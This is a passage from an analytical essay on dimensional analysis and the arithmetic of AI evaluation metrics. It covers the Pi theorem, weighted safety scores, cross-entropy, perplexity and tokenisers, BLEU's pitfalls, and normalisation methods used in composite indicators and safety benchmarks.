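Lower is better on both measures, so the small service has the better sum, although a conversation with it is over 400 times as likely to go wrong. An evaluator who writes small shares per million gets 12 + 6 = 18 for the large service and 5,000 + 5 = 5,005 for the small one, which reverses the ranking. But 12 per million is the same number as 0.000012, so this evaluator has multiplied the share by a million without saying so. The Pi theorem doesn't rule this out, because it deals only with changes in the base units. Bridgman points to the same gap in the pendulum problem, where the angle is dimensionless but can be measured in degrees or radians.

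Software that checks dimensions can't catch it either. *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem* (Botta and Jansson, 2026) describes a programming language that builds the rules of dimensions into the types of its variables. A checker of this kind can reject the sum of a refusal rate and a time before the program runs, but it would accept 0.000012 + 6 because both numbers are dimensionless.

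### What counts as a dimension

The two products above depend on treating outputs and conversations as plain numbers, as the standard vocabulary of measurement does with counts. One could instead treat a conversation as its own unit, like a metre. The conversation rate then has exponent 1 for conversations and −1 for time. This adds a row to the matrix, which raises its rank to 2 and leaves only one product. Which product remains depends on how the evaluator describes a harmful output.

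| Dimensions | Rank | Dimensionless products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time only | 1 | Harmful share (0.000012); harmful outputs before detection (6) |
| Time and conversations, with harmful outputs as plain numbers | 2 | Harmful outputs before detection (6) |
| Time and conversations, with each harmful output counted as a harmful conversation | 2 | Harmful share (0.000012) |
| Time, conversations and outputs | 3 | None |

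In the second row, the share becomes 0.000012 harmful outputs per conversation, which has a dimension. In the third, the 6 becomes 6 conversations. In both cases, Fourier's rule forbids the sum that it allowed when time was the only dimension, even though the chatbot has not changed.

Physicists had the same argument in 1915. Lord Rayleigh had used dimensions to study how fast a warm body loses heat to a stream of liquid. The problem has six quantities, and Rayleigh used four base dimensions: length, time, heat and temperature. That leaves two dimensionless products, one of which is a function of the other. Riabouchinsky objected that temperature is the average energy of moving molecules, which reduces the base dimensions to three. There are then three products, and the answer is much vaguer. Rayleigh replied that it would be a paradox if knowing more about heat left us worse off.

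Bridgman's solution is to use as many base dimensions as possible without adding conversion constants to the equations that govern the problem. The equations for heat flow never convert temperature into molecular energy, so Rayleigh could treat the two as separate dimensions. This is sensible advice in physics, where people know the equations, but there are no governing equations for a chatbot. Whether a harmful output is a kind of conversation depends on what the evaluator wants to know, so someone has to decide which quantities are unlike before applying the rule against adding them.

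### Temple's argument about decisions

Elliot Temple, who writes on the philosophy of knowledge, extends the rule to all decisions, such as choosing a car or a pet. Temple treats cuteness and price as different dimensions, like length and time. The argument therefore also applies to scores made of dimensionless numbers, which can be added under Fourier's rule.

Temple compares the factors in a decision to terms in algebra. Suppose one option scores 3 on *x*, 8 on *y* and 5 on *z*, and another scores 9, 1 and 2. Their totals are 3*x* + 8*y* + 5*z* and 9*x* + *y* + 2*z*. Nobody can reduce either total to a single term, or say which is larger, without knowing how *x*, *y* and *z* convert into one another. Dropping the letters and comparing 16 with 12 is like adding acres, hours and grams. Converting *n* factors into a single unit takes *n* − 1 conversion rates, so this example needs two. Feet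 convert into metres at the same rate for everybody, but Temple argues that rates between dimensions exist only in special circumstances, such as when a shop offers a price per gram of gold.

People often try to avoid this problem by converting every factor into points for how good it is and adding the points. Temple answers that converting two factors into points implies a conversion between the factors themselves. If a unit of cuteness is worth 2 points and a unit of friendliness is worth 4, then one unit of friendliness is worth two of cuteness. Someone who doesn't know how to trade cuteness against friendliness therefore can't have a sound way of turning both into points. In practice, Temple says, people adjust the weights until the results look reasonable. Compilers of college rankings, for example, may start from the idea that Harvard is good and give high weights to whatever Harvard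 is good at.

This argument raises a problem for the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, whose equal weights make one point for miscalibration count as much as one point for hazardous virology answers. If nobody would defend that equivalence when asked about it directly, putting both results on a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't justify it.

Still, the algebra proves less than Temple wants, because it shows that a sum needs conversion rates but not whether any exist. Temple admits that chess programs have used them with great success. A typical program values a rook at 5 pawns and a queen at 9.75, adds up the material and other advantages on each side, looks many moves ahead, and beats the best human players. Temple explains that chess has fixed rules, a clear objective and no outside circumstances, whereas life is rarely like that.

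That seems fair, but it makes adding unlike quantities more or less difficult rather than impossible. Temple is looking for a method that works for any decision, and no set of rates could do that. A hospital choosing a chatbot to answer patients' questions needs rates for only one decision. Its problem is messier than chess, since people disagree about the objective, but much narrower than life in general. Temple would have the hospital turn each factor into a pass or a fail and accept only a chatbot that passes everything, which is one way to combine results without adding them.

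### Coefficients with units

The main reply to the whole view is that people don't have to add the bare numbers. They can multiply each by a coefficient first, and the coefficient can carry units of its own. Statisticians do this in every regression equation. Suppose one of them finds the following formula (with made-up numbers) for how many incidents a model causes in a month:

incidents = 50 − 40 × refusal rate − 3 × hours to get past safeguards

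The 3 is in incidents per hour, so multiplying it by a number of hours gives a number of incidents. Every term is a number of incidents, which satisfies Fourier's rule. Switching to minutes changes the 3 to 0.05, but the predictions are still 6 incidents for model A and 11.7 for model B.

The same repair works for the evaluator's score. The evaluator can define it as the refusal rate plus *w* times the time, with *w* equal to, for example, 0.1 per hour. Model A then scores 0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15 and model B scores 0.80 + 0.21 = 1.01. In minutes, *w* becomes about 0.00167 per minute, and both scores stay the same. The evaluator's original sums in hours and in minutes ranked the models differently because they used *w* values of 1 and 60 per hour, respectively.

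This device is older than Fourier's rule. Baez (2024), in *Dimensional Analysis in Algebra and Geometry*, finds it in a book Descartes published in 1637. Descartes wanted to subtract a length *b* from *a*²*b*², which is a product of four lengths. He divided *a*²*b*² once by "unity", a 1 that carries a unit, like 1 metre, and multiplied *b* by it twice, so that both terms became volumes. Mathematicians can do the same to any polynomial.

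Physical laws also use constants to make dimensions match. Newton's law of gravitation sets a force equal to *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The product of two masses divided by a squared distance doesn't have the dimensions of a force, so the constant *G* has the dimensions needed to make the two sides match.

In 1905, the physicist and mathematician Tatiana Ehrenfest-Afanassjewa argued that an equation between quantities of different kinds always contains a factor of this sort, and that one can always make the equation homogeneous by giving the factor suitable dimensions, as Jalloh (2025) recounts in *Tatiana Ehrenfest-Afanassjewa’s Contributions to Dimensional Analysis*. By 1916 she had recognized that if physicists may add such factors freely, homogeneity "can no longer impose any restrictions on the form of physical equations".

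The reply is correct, and it refutes the claim that a sum of unlike quantities can never make sense. The Pi theorem doesn't rule out such a sum either. A refusal rate, a time and a coefficient *w* are three quantities with one base dimension, so they form two dimensionless products, the refusal rate and *w* × time. The theorem allows these to be added or combined in any other way. Bridgman shows that this is general. Giving each variable its own constant can make any empirical formula hold in all units, but there are then usually at least as many dimensionless products as original variables, so the theorem provides no new information.

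The difference between good and bad coefficients, then, can't be their units. Physicists have measured *G*, and the same value works for falling stones and for planets. A regression coefficient may change from one set of data to the next, but a statistician can still test it by counting next month's incidents. A safety score isn't supposed to match any third quantity, like the number of incidents, so no measurement could show that a *w* of 0.1 per hour is wrong. It needs some other justification, and the natural candidate is a judgement about how much refusal is worth an hour of resistance.

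Bridgman thought most biological measurements were in a similar state in 1922. Biologists could describe their results but seemed to need as many constants as variables. He suggested that mastering a field more or less amounts to finding a small set of constants that covers all of it. By that standard, AI evaluation has not yet mastered its subject.

### What the theorem doesn't settle

The Pi theorem is about relations that hold in every system of units. A score isn't such a relation, because somebody has defined it. Defining it as the refusal rate plus the time divided by one hour gives model A 2.95 in any units. The definition can be arbitrary or useless but not false. Bridgman similarly says there is no reason why someone shouldn't take the hyperbolic sine of a number of hours, although physicists normally apply that function only to dimensionless numbers.

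The theorem applies again when someone uses the score to make predictions. Valorani calls it a fundamental inconsistency when a model's predictions change with the units. If an evaluator claims that models with higher scores cause fewer incidents, the claim has to hold whether time is measured in minutes or hours, so the definition has to keep the one hour.

Even then, the theorem doesn't determine which function of the products to use. The large chatbot service had a harmful share of 0.000012 and 6 harmful outputs before detection, and the small one had 0.005 and 5. The small service has the better (lower) score if the two numbers are added, 5.005 against 6.000012, but the large one does if they are multiplied, 0.000072 against 0.025. Both calculations give the same results in hours as in days. A score could also use only the share, only the count, or whichever is worse after some rescaling.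 A regulator who cares about the total number of people harmed might look only at the counts, while a parent choosing a chatbot for a child might look only at the shares.

The theorem also allows any independent set of products, so the large service's results can equally be reduced to 6 harmful outputs and 500,000 conversations before detection. These add up to 500,006, a number determined mostly by how popular the service is.

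An important variable can also be left out without any sign that it is missing. Bridgman tells of trying to find how long two bodies take to orbit each other from their masses and the distance between them. The only dimensionless product is the ratio of the masses, so the time can't appear in the answer, and it is clear that something is missing, namely *G*. But Bridgman worried about problems where a missing constant gives no such sign, and nobody finds out "until a Quebec bridge falls down". The pendulum without its angle was a mild case. The same happens with the chatbot data, where 12, 1,000,000 and 0.5 give two valid products and nothing in the arithmetic shows that the severity of the harmful outputs is missing.

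## Whether cross-entropy, perplexity and BLEU are free of units

Fourier's rule allows dimensionless numbers to be added, and many numbers that AI researchers report are dimensionless. Cross-entropy and perplexity measure how well a language model predicts a text. BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Switching from hours to minutes changes none of the three. But they depend on other choices, such as the base of a logarithm or how a program splits text into pieces, and these choices can reverse a ranking, just as the unit of time did for models A and B.

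### Cross-entropy

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. A good model gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next. To score a whole text, researchers want a measure of surprise that they can add up across tokens, but probabilities multiply. If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/4, it gives the pair a probability of 1/8. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the loss on a token with probability *p* is −log *p*. Apart from a constant factor, this is the only continuous function of *p* with that property.

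For a text with tokens *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, the total loss is

*L* = −log *p*(*t*₁) − log *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) − … − log *p*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Dividing by *n* gives the average loss per token, and this is what researchers usually report as the cross-entropy. Strictly speaking, cross-entropy is an average over everything that could happen, weighted by the true probabilities *P*(*x*):

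*H*(*P*, *Q*) = −Σ *P*(*x*) log *Q*(*x*)

Here *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to *x*, and a test text serves as a sample from *P*. For example, suppose a model predicts heads with probability 0.8 for a fair coin. With logarithms to base 2, its cross-entropy is 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 2.32 = 1.32. A model that predicted heads with probability 0.5 would get 1, the lowest possible value for this coin. The excess of 0.32 is the model's divergence from the true distribution. Developers also use this kind of divergence as a penalty in training.

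A probability is dimensionless, and so is its logarithm. Cross-entropy is therefore dimensionless too, but it still has an arbitrary unit, like an angle measured in degrees or radians. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2, and one nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits. Changing the base multiplies every loss by the same constant.

A model's total loss on a text, measured in bits, is about the number of bits a compression program needs to store the text using the model's probabilities. If the total loss on a 1,000-byte text is 700 nats, which is about 1,010 bits or 126 bytes, the program could shrink the text to about an eighth of its size.

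### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token. With nats it is *e* to the power *L*/*n*, and with bits it is 2 to the power *L*/*n*. Both give the same number, because the exponential undoes the logarithm. The definition in *zip2zip* (2025), which presents a tokeniser that adapts to the text while the model runs, contains no logarithm at all:

perplexity = (product of the *n* token probabilities)^(−1/*n*)

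Perplexity is one over the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens. A model that always divides its probability evenly among 16 tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 16, which is why people describe perplexity as the number of equally likely choices at each step.

Perplexity does not depend on the base of the logarithm, but it still depends on how the text is divided into tokens, because the loss is averaged per token. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may treat "unbelievable" as one token or as three. Two models with different tokenisers can therefore have the same total loss, say 700 nats on a 1,000-byte text, but different perplexities.

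| | 250 tokens | 200 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss per token | 2.8 nats | 3.5 nats |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 33.1 |
| Bits per byte | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Perplexity per byte | 2.01 | 2.01 |

Both models give the text the same probability, but the one with longer tokens has twice the perplexity. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of what makes a good tokeniser, calls token-level perplexity biased against tokenisers that produce shorter sequences. The bias can also favour a model that has never seen a language's script. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes such a model, whose tokeniser breaks the unfamiliar text into very small pieces, perhaps single bytes. The larger number of tokens artificially lowers the perplexity.

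### Bits per byte

The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokeniser. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from the loss per token in nats:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss per token ÷ ln 2)

For the model with 250 tokens, this is 0.25 × 2.8 ÷ 0.693 = 1.01. But bits per byte also depends on the language, because the standard encoding of text uses one byte for an English letter and two for a Russian one. A model with a loss of 2 bits per letter in both languages would get 2 bits per byte in English and only 1 in Russian.

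Even within a language, bits per byte depends on the tokeniser in a less obvious way. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested it on untrained models, which give every token about the same probability. If the tokeniser has a vocabulary of *V* tokens, each token costs such a model log₂ *V* bits, so

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ *V*

An untrained model gets 8 bits per byte if its tokeniser treats each byte as a token, which gives a vocabulary of 256. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that average four bytes each, an untrained model gets 15.6 ÷ 4 = 3.9 bits per byte. A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens, but the model has a higher loss on each one. Schaeffer and Koyejo found the lowest score at a vocabulary of about 24,000 for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian.

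The head start comes from the way developers build tokenisers. They usually merge strings that are common in real text into single tokens, so even a model that picks tokens at random produces common strings more often than rare ones. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can get rid of this head start without losing something else. They list three desirable properties:

- With a given tokeniser, only the true probabilities get the best expected score.
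- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however their tokenisers cut it up.
- Untrained models get the same score with every tokeniser.

The proof takes two tokenisers whose untrained models, *U* and *W*, make different predictions. Suppose real text follows the probabilities of *U*. Another model with *U*'s tokeniser could make the same predictions as *W*. That model must score worse than *U*, because only the true probabilities get the best score. It must also score the same as *W*, because their predictions are the same. So *W* scores worse than *U*, and the two untrained models can't have the same score.

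Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third. It seems the right choice for measuring how well a model and its tokeniser together predict text, since the head start is real compression, but it is a poor measure of how much the model learned in training. Subtracting each tokeniser's untrained score would measure that, but then two models with identical predictions could get different scores.

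Researchers have also tried subtracting the loss of a simple baseline that uses only token frequencies. In 2024, Tao and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.989 between this adjusted loss and bits per character, but they had pooled models of different sizes, and larger models do better on both metrics. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the effect of size, the correlation fell to 0.057, which suggests that the metrics are not interchangeable. The best vocabulary size in the same data also depended on the metric. For every model size, bits per character was best at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, while the adjusted loss was best somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128.

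A lower loss also does not guarantee better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed 85 models with the same layers and training documents but different tokenisers, and compared the models' bits per byte on four benchmarks with their scores on them. A strong link would give correlations near −1, since lower bits per byte should go with higher scores. The correlations ranged from −0.30 for a set of mathematics problems to +0.02 for a test of grammar. This is partly because bits per byte measures how well a model predicts the whole correct answer, including its format and wording, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest.

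### Averaging losses and averaging perplexities

Suppose two models use the same tokeniser, so differences in token length don't affect the comparison. On two texts with the same number of tokens, model P has losses of 2 and 4 nats per token (lower is better), and model Q has a loss of 3.1 nats per token on both.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model P, loss per token | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
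| Model Q, loss per token | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Model P, perplexity | 7.4 | 54.6 | 31.0 |
| Model Q, perplexity | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

P has the better mean loss and Q has the better mean perplexity. On each text separately, loss and perplexity rank the models the same way, because perplexity increases with loss. The averages rank them differently because perplexity grows exponentially, so the same increase in loss adds more perplexity when the loss is already high. Raising a loss from 2 to 3 adds 12.7 to the perplexity, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds 34.5, so P's bad result on the second text outweighs its good result on the first in the mean perplexity.

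All the numbers in the table are dimensionless, but the two means measure different things. The mean loss shows that model P would compress the two texts into fewer bits. The mean perplexity gives more weight to texts on which a model has a high loss. Anyone who wants that should be able to explain why the weight should grow exponentially with the loss.

Another problem with mean perplexity is that its ranking can depend on the unit of text. Suppose the tokens average six bytes in both texts. Perplexity per byte is then the sixth root of perplexity per token. P gets 1.396 and 1.948, with a mean of 1.672, and Q gets 1.676 on both texts, so P now narrowly wins on mean perplexity as well.

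This is the same kind of failure as with refusals and hours, but it comes from raising to a power instead of multiplying. Multiplying all the numbers by the same factor can't reverse the order of two arithmetic means, but raising them all to the same power can. Neither operation changes the order of two geometric means, since the geometric mean of the sixth roots is the sixth root of the geometric mean. The geometric mean perplexity is 20.1 for P and 22.2 for Q, so P leads whether the unit is the token, the byte or the page. This mean is the exponential of the mean loss, so it gives the same ranking as the mean loss.

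### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 as a quick substitute for human ratings of translations. It compares a system's output with one or more human translations, called references. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the *n*-gram precision *p*ₙ is the share of *n*-grams in the output that also occur in a reference. Repeating a word more often than the reference does earns no extra credit, so an output that contains "the" seven times gets credit for only two if the reference contains it twice.

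Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a system could output only the few words it was sure of. BLEU therefore multiplies the precisions by a brevity penalty, which depends on the length *c* of the output and the length *r* of the reference:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The penalty BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise. Suppose a system's precisions over a whole test are 0.6, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15, and its output has 18 words for every 20 in the reference. The product of the precisions is 0.009, and its fourth root is 0.308. The penalty is *e*^(−0.111) = 0.895. BLEU is 0.308 × 0.895 = 0.276, which many researchers would write as 27.6.

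Every part of this formula is a ratio of two counts, so BLEU is dimensionless. The formula still contains choices that no theorem about units can justify, such as the base *e* in the brevity penalty. With base 2, the penalty would be 0.926 and the score 0.285.

Papineni's team chose a geometric mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as *n* grows. In the example, each precision is a little over 0.6 times the previous one. An arithmetic mean would depend mostly on single words, which have the highest precision but show little about word order. Raising *p*₄ from 0.15 to 0.20, an increase of a third, adds 0.0125 to the arithmetic mean. Raising *p*₁ from 0.60 to 0.65, an increase of a twelfth, adds the same amount. The first change raises the geometric mean by 7.5 per cent and the second raises it by 2 per cent.

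The drawback is that a single zero makes the whole score zero. Suppose the reference is "Do not mix bleach with ammonia." One system leaves out "not", and another writes "Never combine bleach with ammonia." The table gives their scores under three sets of rules.

| Output | Full stop attached to "ammonia" | Full stop as a separate token | Separate full stop and a second reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
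| Do mix bleach with ammonia. | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Never combine bleach with ammonia. | 0 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

When the full stop is attached to "ammonia", the correct translation shares no run of four tokens with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero, while the dangerous translation scores 0.58. Treating the full stop as a separate token produces a match, "bleach with ammonia" plus the full stop, and raises the correct translation's score to 0.43. The correct translation scores higher than the dangerous one only when a second reference happens to use the same words.

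Many programs avoid zeros by smoothing, which replaces a zero with a small positive number. SacreBLEU, a standard program for computing BLEU, would by default count half a match here, giving the correct translation in the first column 0.33 instead of 0. So a BLEU score depends on the tokeniser, the references and the smoothing rule, and it means little unless researchers report all three. SacreBLEU needs special tokenisers for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, because a rule that splits English text at spaces doesn't work for them.

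Averaging BLEU scores causes trouble too. BLEU is meant for whole test sets, where a program adds up the matches in all the sentences before computing the four precisions. If the two bleach sentences in the first column were a test set, the pooled precisions would be 0.8, 0.625, 0.5 and 0.25, and BLEU would be 0.41, whereas the mean of the two separate scores is 0.29.

### BLEU in translation research

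Every year the organisers of WMT, the main machine translation conference, test how well automatic metrics agree with human ratings. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report results for 14 language pairs with human references. At the system level, they measured how often a metric and the human raters agreed on which of two systems was better, allowing for statistical uncertainty. At the segment level, they compared translations of the same passage.

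| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.669 |
| BLEU | Matching words | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.657 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.624 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.621 |

BLEU did better than this ranking's two trained metrics, which surprised the organisers. Lavie and colleagues suggest that harder texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages may have contributed, but they don't claim to have explained the result. They found that some translation systems had probably been optimised for the trained metrics. When those systems were excluded, COMET-22's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, about the same as BLEU's. Hardly anyone trains a system for a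 high BLEU score any more, which may have made BLEU more trustworthy.

BLEU needs good reference translations. Human raters sometimes ranked the references in the middle of the field, for example around tenth of 19 for English to Russian. BLEU's agreement with the raters was 0.15 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with good ones. Lavie and colleagues found that two BLEU scores must differ by 3.0 points on the 100-point scale before we can be 80 per cent confident that human raters would also see a significant difference, yet researchers have commonly treated half a point as a real improvement.

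To save computing time, the organisers calculated the system-level figures in the table by averaging each metric's segment scores instead of pooling the counts, which they admit is "technically incorrect" for BLEU. When they repeated the comparison with a method that needs no such averaging, BLEU's agreement fell only from 0.770 to 0.767. But averaging and pooling gave very different results in the bleach example, so how much the mistake matters depends on the data.

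Other results are worse for BLEU. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that BLEU was close to random at predicting human judgements of translations from Spanish to Esperanto, though moderately good in the other direction. COMET and MetricX agreed best with the human judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which covers WMT's main translation contest, relied on trained metrics and language models, and used chrF++, which matches characters as well as words, only for Bhojpuri and Maasai. The AI company Cohere has dropped older trained metrics as well. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that these no longer track human ratings well, so Cohere uses GPT-5.6 Sol to rate accuracy and fluency separately and averages the two ratings.

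For its 2026 evaluation task, WMT (2026) planned to keep BLEU as a baseline, along with spBLEU, which counts matching parts of words instead of whole words. The references are now machine translations that people have corrected or that a program has selected. Such references could favour systems similar to the one that produced them.

*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces some of the 2026 results alongside those of its own metric, TransRubric. At the system level, spBLEU's agreement with human raters was 0.885, compared with 0.924 for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.862 for COMET-22. At the segment level, spBLEU was much further behind Gemini, at 0.566 compared with 0.736. BLEU and its variants therefore still seem useful for comparing whole systems, but less so for judging individual translations.

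The Tencent team's overall ranking averages two unlike dimensionless numbers, a segment-level correlation and a system-level accuracy.

| Metric | Segment level (correlation) | System level (accuracy) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransRubric | 0.744 | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |

A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and an accuracy from 0 to 1. If the team had first rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1, TransRubric's segment-level lead of 0.008 would have shrunk to 0.004. Gemini leads by 0.004 at the system level, so the two metrics would have tied.

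### Likelihood and text similarity in safety tests

The published safety scores described earlier don't include BLEU or perplexity, but some narrower tests use metrics of this kind. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate generated text, describes a 2023 study of models that write harmful code. Researchers often used BLEU and a similar metric, ROUGE, to evaluate such models, but the study found that neither captured whether the code was semantically correct. Exact matches and edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, agreed better with human judges. Code is a hard case for BLEU because one wrong character can stop a program from running, while renaming every variable doesn't change what it does.

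Serious translation errors can also matter for safety. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could flag catastrophic translations, meaning those that human raters scored below 10 out of 100. They measured success with a percentage that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. For English to Serbian, where some systems used the wrong script, BLEU scored 18 per cent, Claude 4 scored 73 per cent and a second human rater scored 86 per cent.

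Perplexity can help to detect hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a model. *Ask a Local* (2025) compares the perplexities that several specialised models give to each word of an answer. The models have different tokenisers and training data, so their raw perplexities aren't comparable. The researchers therefore shift and rescale each model's perplexities so that those for the words of the question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They assume that the question contains no hallucinations and should be about equally predictable for every model. This removes differences in level and spread, but applying the same method to the losses would give different results, because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, not a shifted or rescaled version of it.

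Some multiple-choice tests also use likelihood. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe a common testing program that computes the loss for each option and reports two kinds of accuracy. One takes the option with the lowest total loss as the model's answer, and the other takes the option with the lowest loss per character. Suppose a safe answer of 10 characters has a loss of 10 nats and an unsafe answer of 20 characters has a loss of 12. The safe answer has the lower total loss, but the unsafe one has the lower loss per character (0.6 nats per character against 1.0). The same model could therefore pass or fail a safety test depending on whether the evaluator divides the loss by the answer's length.

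### What being dimensionless allows

Suppose an evaluator wants to reward models A and B for predicting ordinary text well, and subtracts each model's loss per byte from its refusal rate.

| | Refusal rate | Loss, bits per byte | Score with bits | Score with nats | Score with perplexity per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.95 | 1.10 | −0.15 | 0.19 | −1.19 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.92 | −0.12 | 0.16 | −1.09 |

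Higher scores are better, so B ranks first when the loss is in bits and A ranks first when it is in nats, although every number is dimensionless. Perplexity doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm, but using it in place of the loss changes how much each improvement in prediction counts, and B ranks first again.

A dimensionless score is guaranteed to stay the same only when the base units change, so an evaluator has to find the other arbitrary choices behind it, vary them one at a time, and check whether the comparison still holds. For example, a comparison of two models' losses on the same text still holds after a change from bits to nats, but the subtraction above does not.

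Some dimensionless numbers can be added meaningfully. The sum of the losses on 250 tokens is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text, which is also roughly the length of the compressed file. This sum is meaningful because of what the losses measure, whereas a refusal rate minus a loss has no comparable interpretation.

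## The view that quantities can be added once normalised

People who build composite scores professionally mostly agree that raw hours and refusal rates should be normalised, or rescaled, before they are added. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) and the OECD published in 2008. Under the heading "Avoid adding up apples and oranges", it lists nine normalisation methods.

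Domínguez-Torreiro (2023), in *Step 4 Normalisation*, slides for a JRC training course, argues for normalising indicators before combining them. Indicators may have different units, such as euros and percentages, or a higher value may be good for one and bad for another, as with employment and unemployment. One may also vary much more than another, so that it would dominate the total even if both were in euros. Once the indicators share a scale, an analyst can average them and say that a country does better on one than on another.

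### Four ways to normalise

Four methods matter most for safety scores. If *x* is the raw result, they are:

- Min-max scaling: (*x* − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest). The lowest result becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
- Z-scores: (*x* − mean) ÷ standard deviation. The results then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- Division by a fixed cap: *x* ÷ cap, with anything above the cap counting as 1.
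- Division by a tolerance level: *x* ÷ the level at which harm is thought to begin. A result of 1 means that the pollutant, or whatever it is, has reached its limit, and results can go higher.

For example, people in Finland averaged 10 years of schooling in the handbook's data, where the lowest country average was 7.1 and the highest was 12. Finland's min-max score is (10 − 7.1) ÷ (12 − 7.1) = 0.59, its z-score is 0.26, and its ratio to the leader's value is 0.83. When lower values are better, the index builder subtracts the result from 1 or, for a z-score, reverses the sign.

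Min-max scores, z-scores and ratios to a reference value are the same whether the analyst counts schooling in years or months. Min-max scores and z-scores also stay the same if the zero point changes, because subtraction cancels the shift, as it does in ratios of temperature differences. Dividing by a reference value removes only the unit, so it is safe for ratio scales but not for interval scales. The JRC shows this with an invented country whose score averages its temperature and humidity, each divided by the leading country's value. From one year to the next, the score rises if temperature is measured in Celsius and falls if it is measured in Fahrenheit, although both changes are too small to show at three decimal places.

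Normalisation fixes the fault in the hasty evaluator's sum, because the min-max scores for models A and B are the same whether time is measured in hours or minutes.

Not all the methods make the indicators equally influential, though. Domínguez-Torreiro applies them to two indicators for the 27 EU countries. The table shows the gap between the best and worst countries on each indicator.

| | Employment rate | Long-term unemployment rate |
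| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw gap, in percentage points | 18.1 | 7.2 |
| After min-max scaling | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After division by the highest value | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| As z-scores | 3.65 | 4.54 |

Dividing by the highest value gives unemployment more than four times the spread of employment, because the employment rates are all fairly close to the highest one. Unemployment would therefore largely determine the ranking in an equally weighted average.

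### aiXamine and SecLens

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) describe a platform for testing the safety, security and privacy of language models. It has 46 tests in nine groups, such as hallucination and resistance to jailbreaks, and they ran it on 121 models. They put every metric on a scale from 0 to 1 to combine and compare scores "without unit-dependent distortions".

Most of the metrics are shares of acceptable responses, which need no rescaling, but some had to be adjusted. One fairness test checks whether a model's predictions about people depend on traits such as gender or race. The usual statistic for such a link, chi-squared, grows with the size of the sample, so the same bias would look worse in a larger dataset. Deniz and colleagues use Cramér's *V*, which corrects for this and runs from 0 to 1, and they report 1 − *V* so that higher is better. Other metrics are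 correlations between models' judgements and people's, for example about privacy. They convert each correlation *r* to (*r* + 1) ÷ 2, which also runs from 0 to 1, but this gives 0.5 to a model whose judgements are uncorrelated with people's.

Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *SecLens*, had a harder job because their measures include dollars and seconds. They tested how well 12 models find security flaws in code, using up to 35 measures, and computed a score out of 100 for each of five types of user, such as a head of security or a chief AI officer. They left shares unchanged, converted correlations as in aiXamine, and scaled everything else using fixed caps, such as $0.50 per task, 120 seconds per task or 60 tasks per minute. For example, a model that takes 30 seconds per task gets 1 − 30/120 = 0.75 for time.

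Halder and colleagues chose fixed caps so that adding models to the comparison or removing them would not change another model's score, as it can under ordinary min-max scaling.

### What a third model does

In min-max scaling, the highest and lowest values usually come from whichever models the evaluator tested. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) ranks ten AI agents on data-science competitions this way. For each competition and time limit, the best agent gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and Pinchuk notes that the scores therefore depend on the range of performance observed. In one competition, many of the agents had errors within a few ten-thousandths of each other. If all ten had been that close, min-max scaling would still have spread their scores from 0 to 1.

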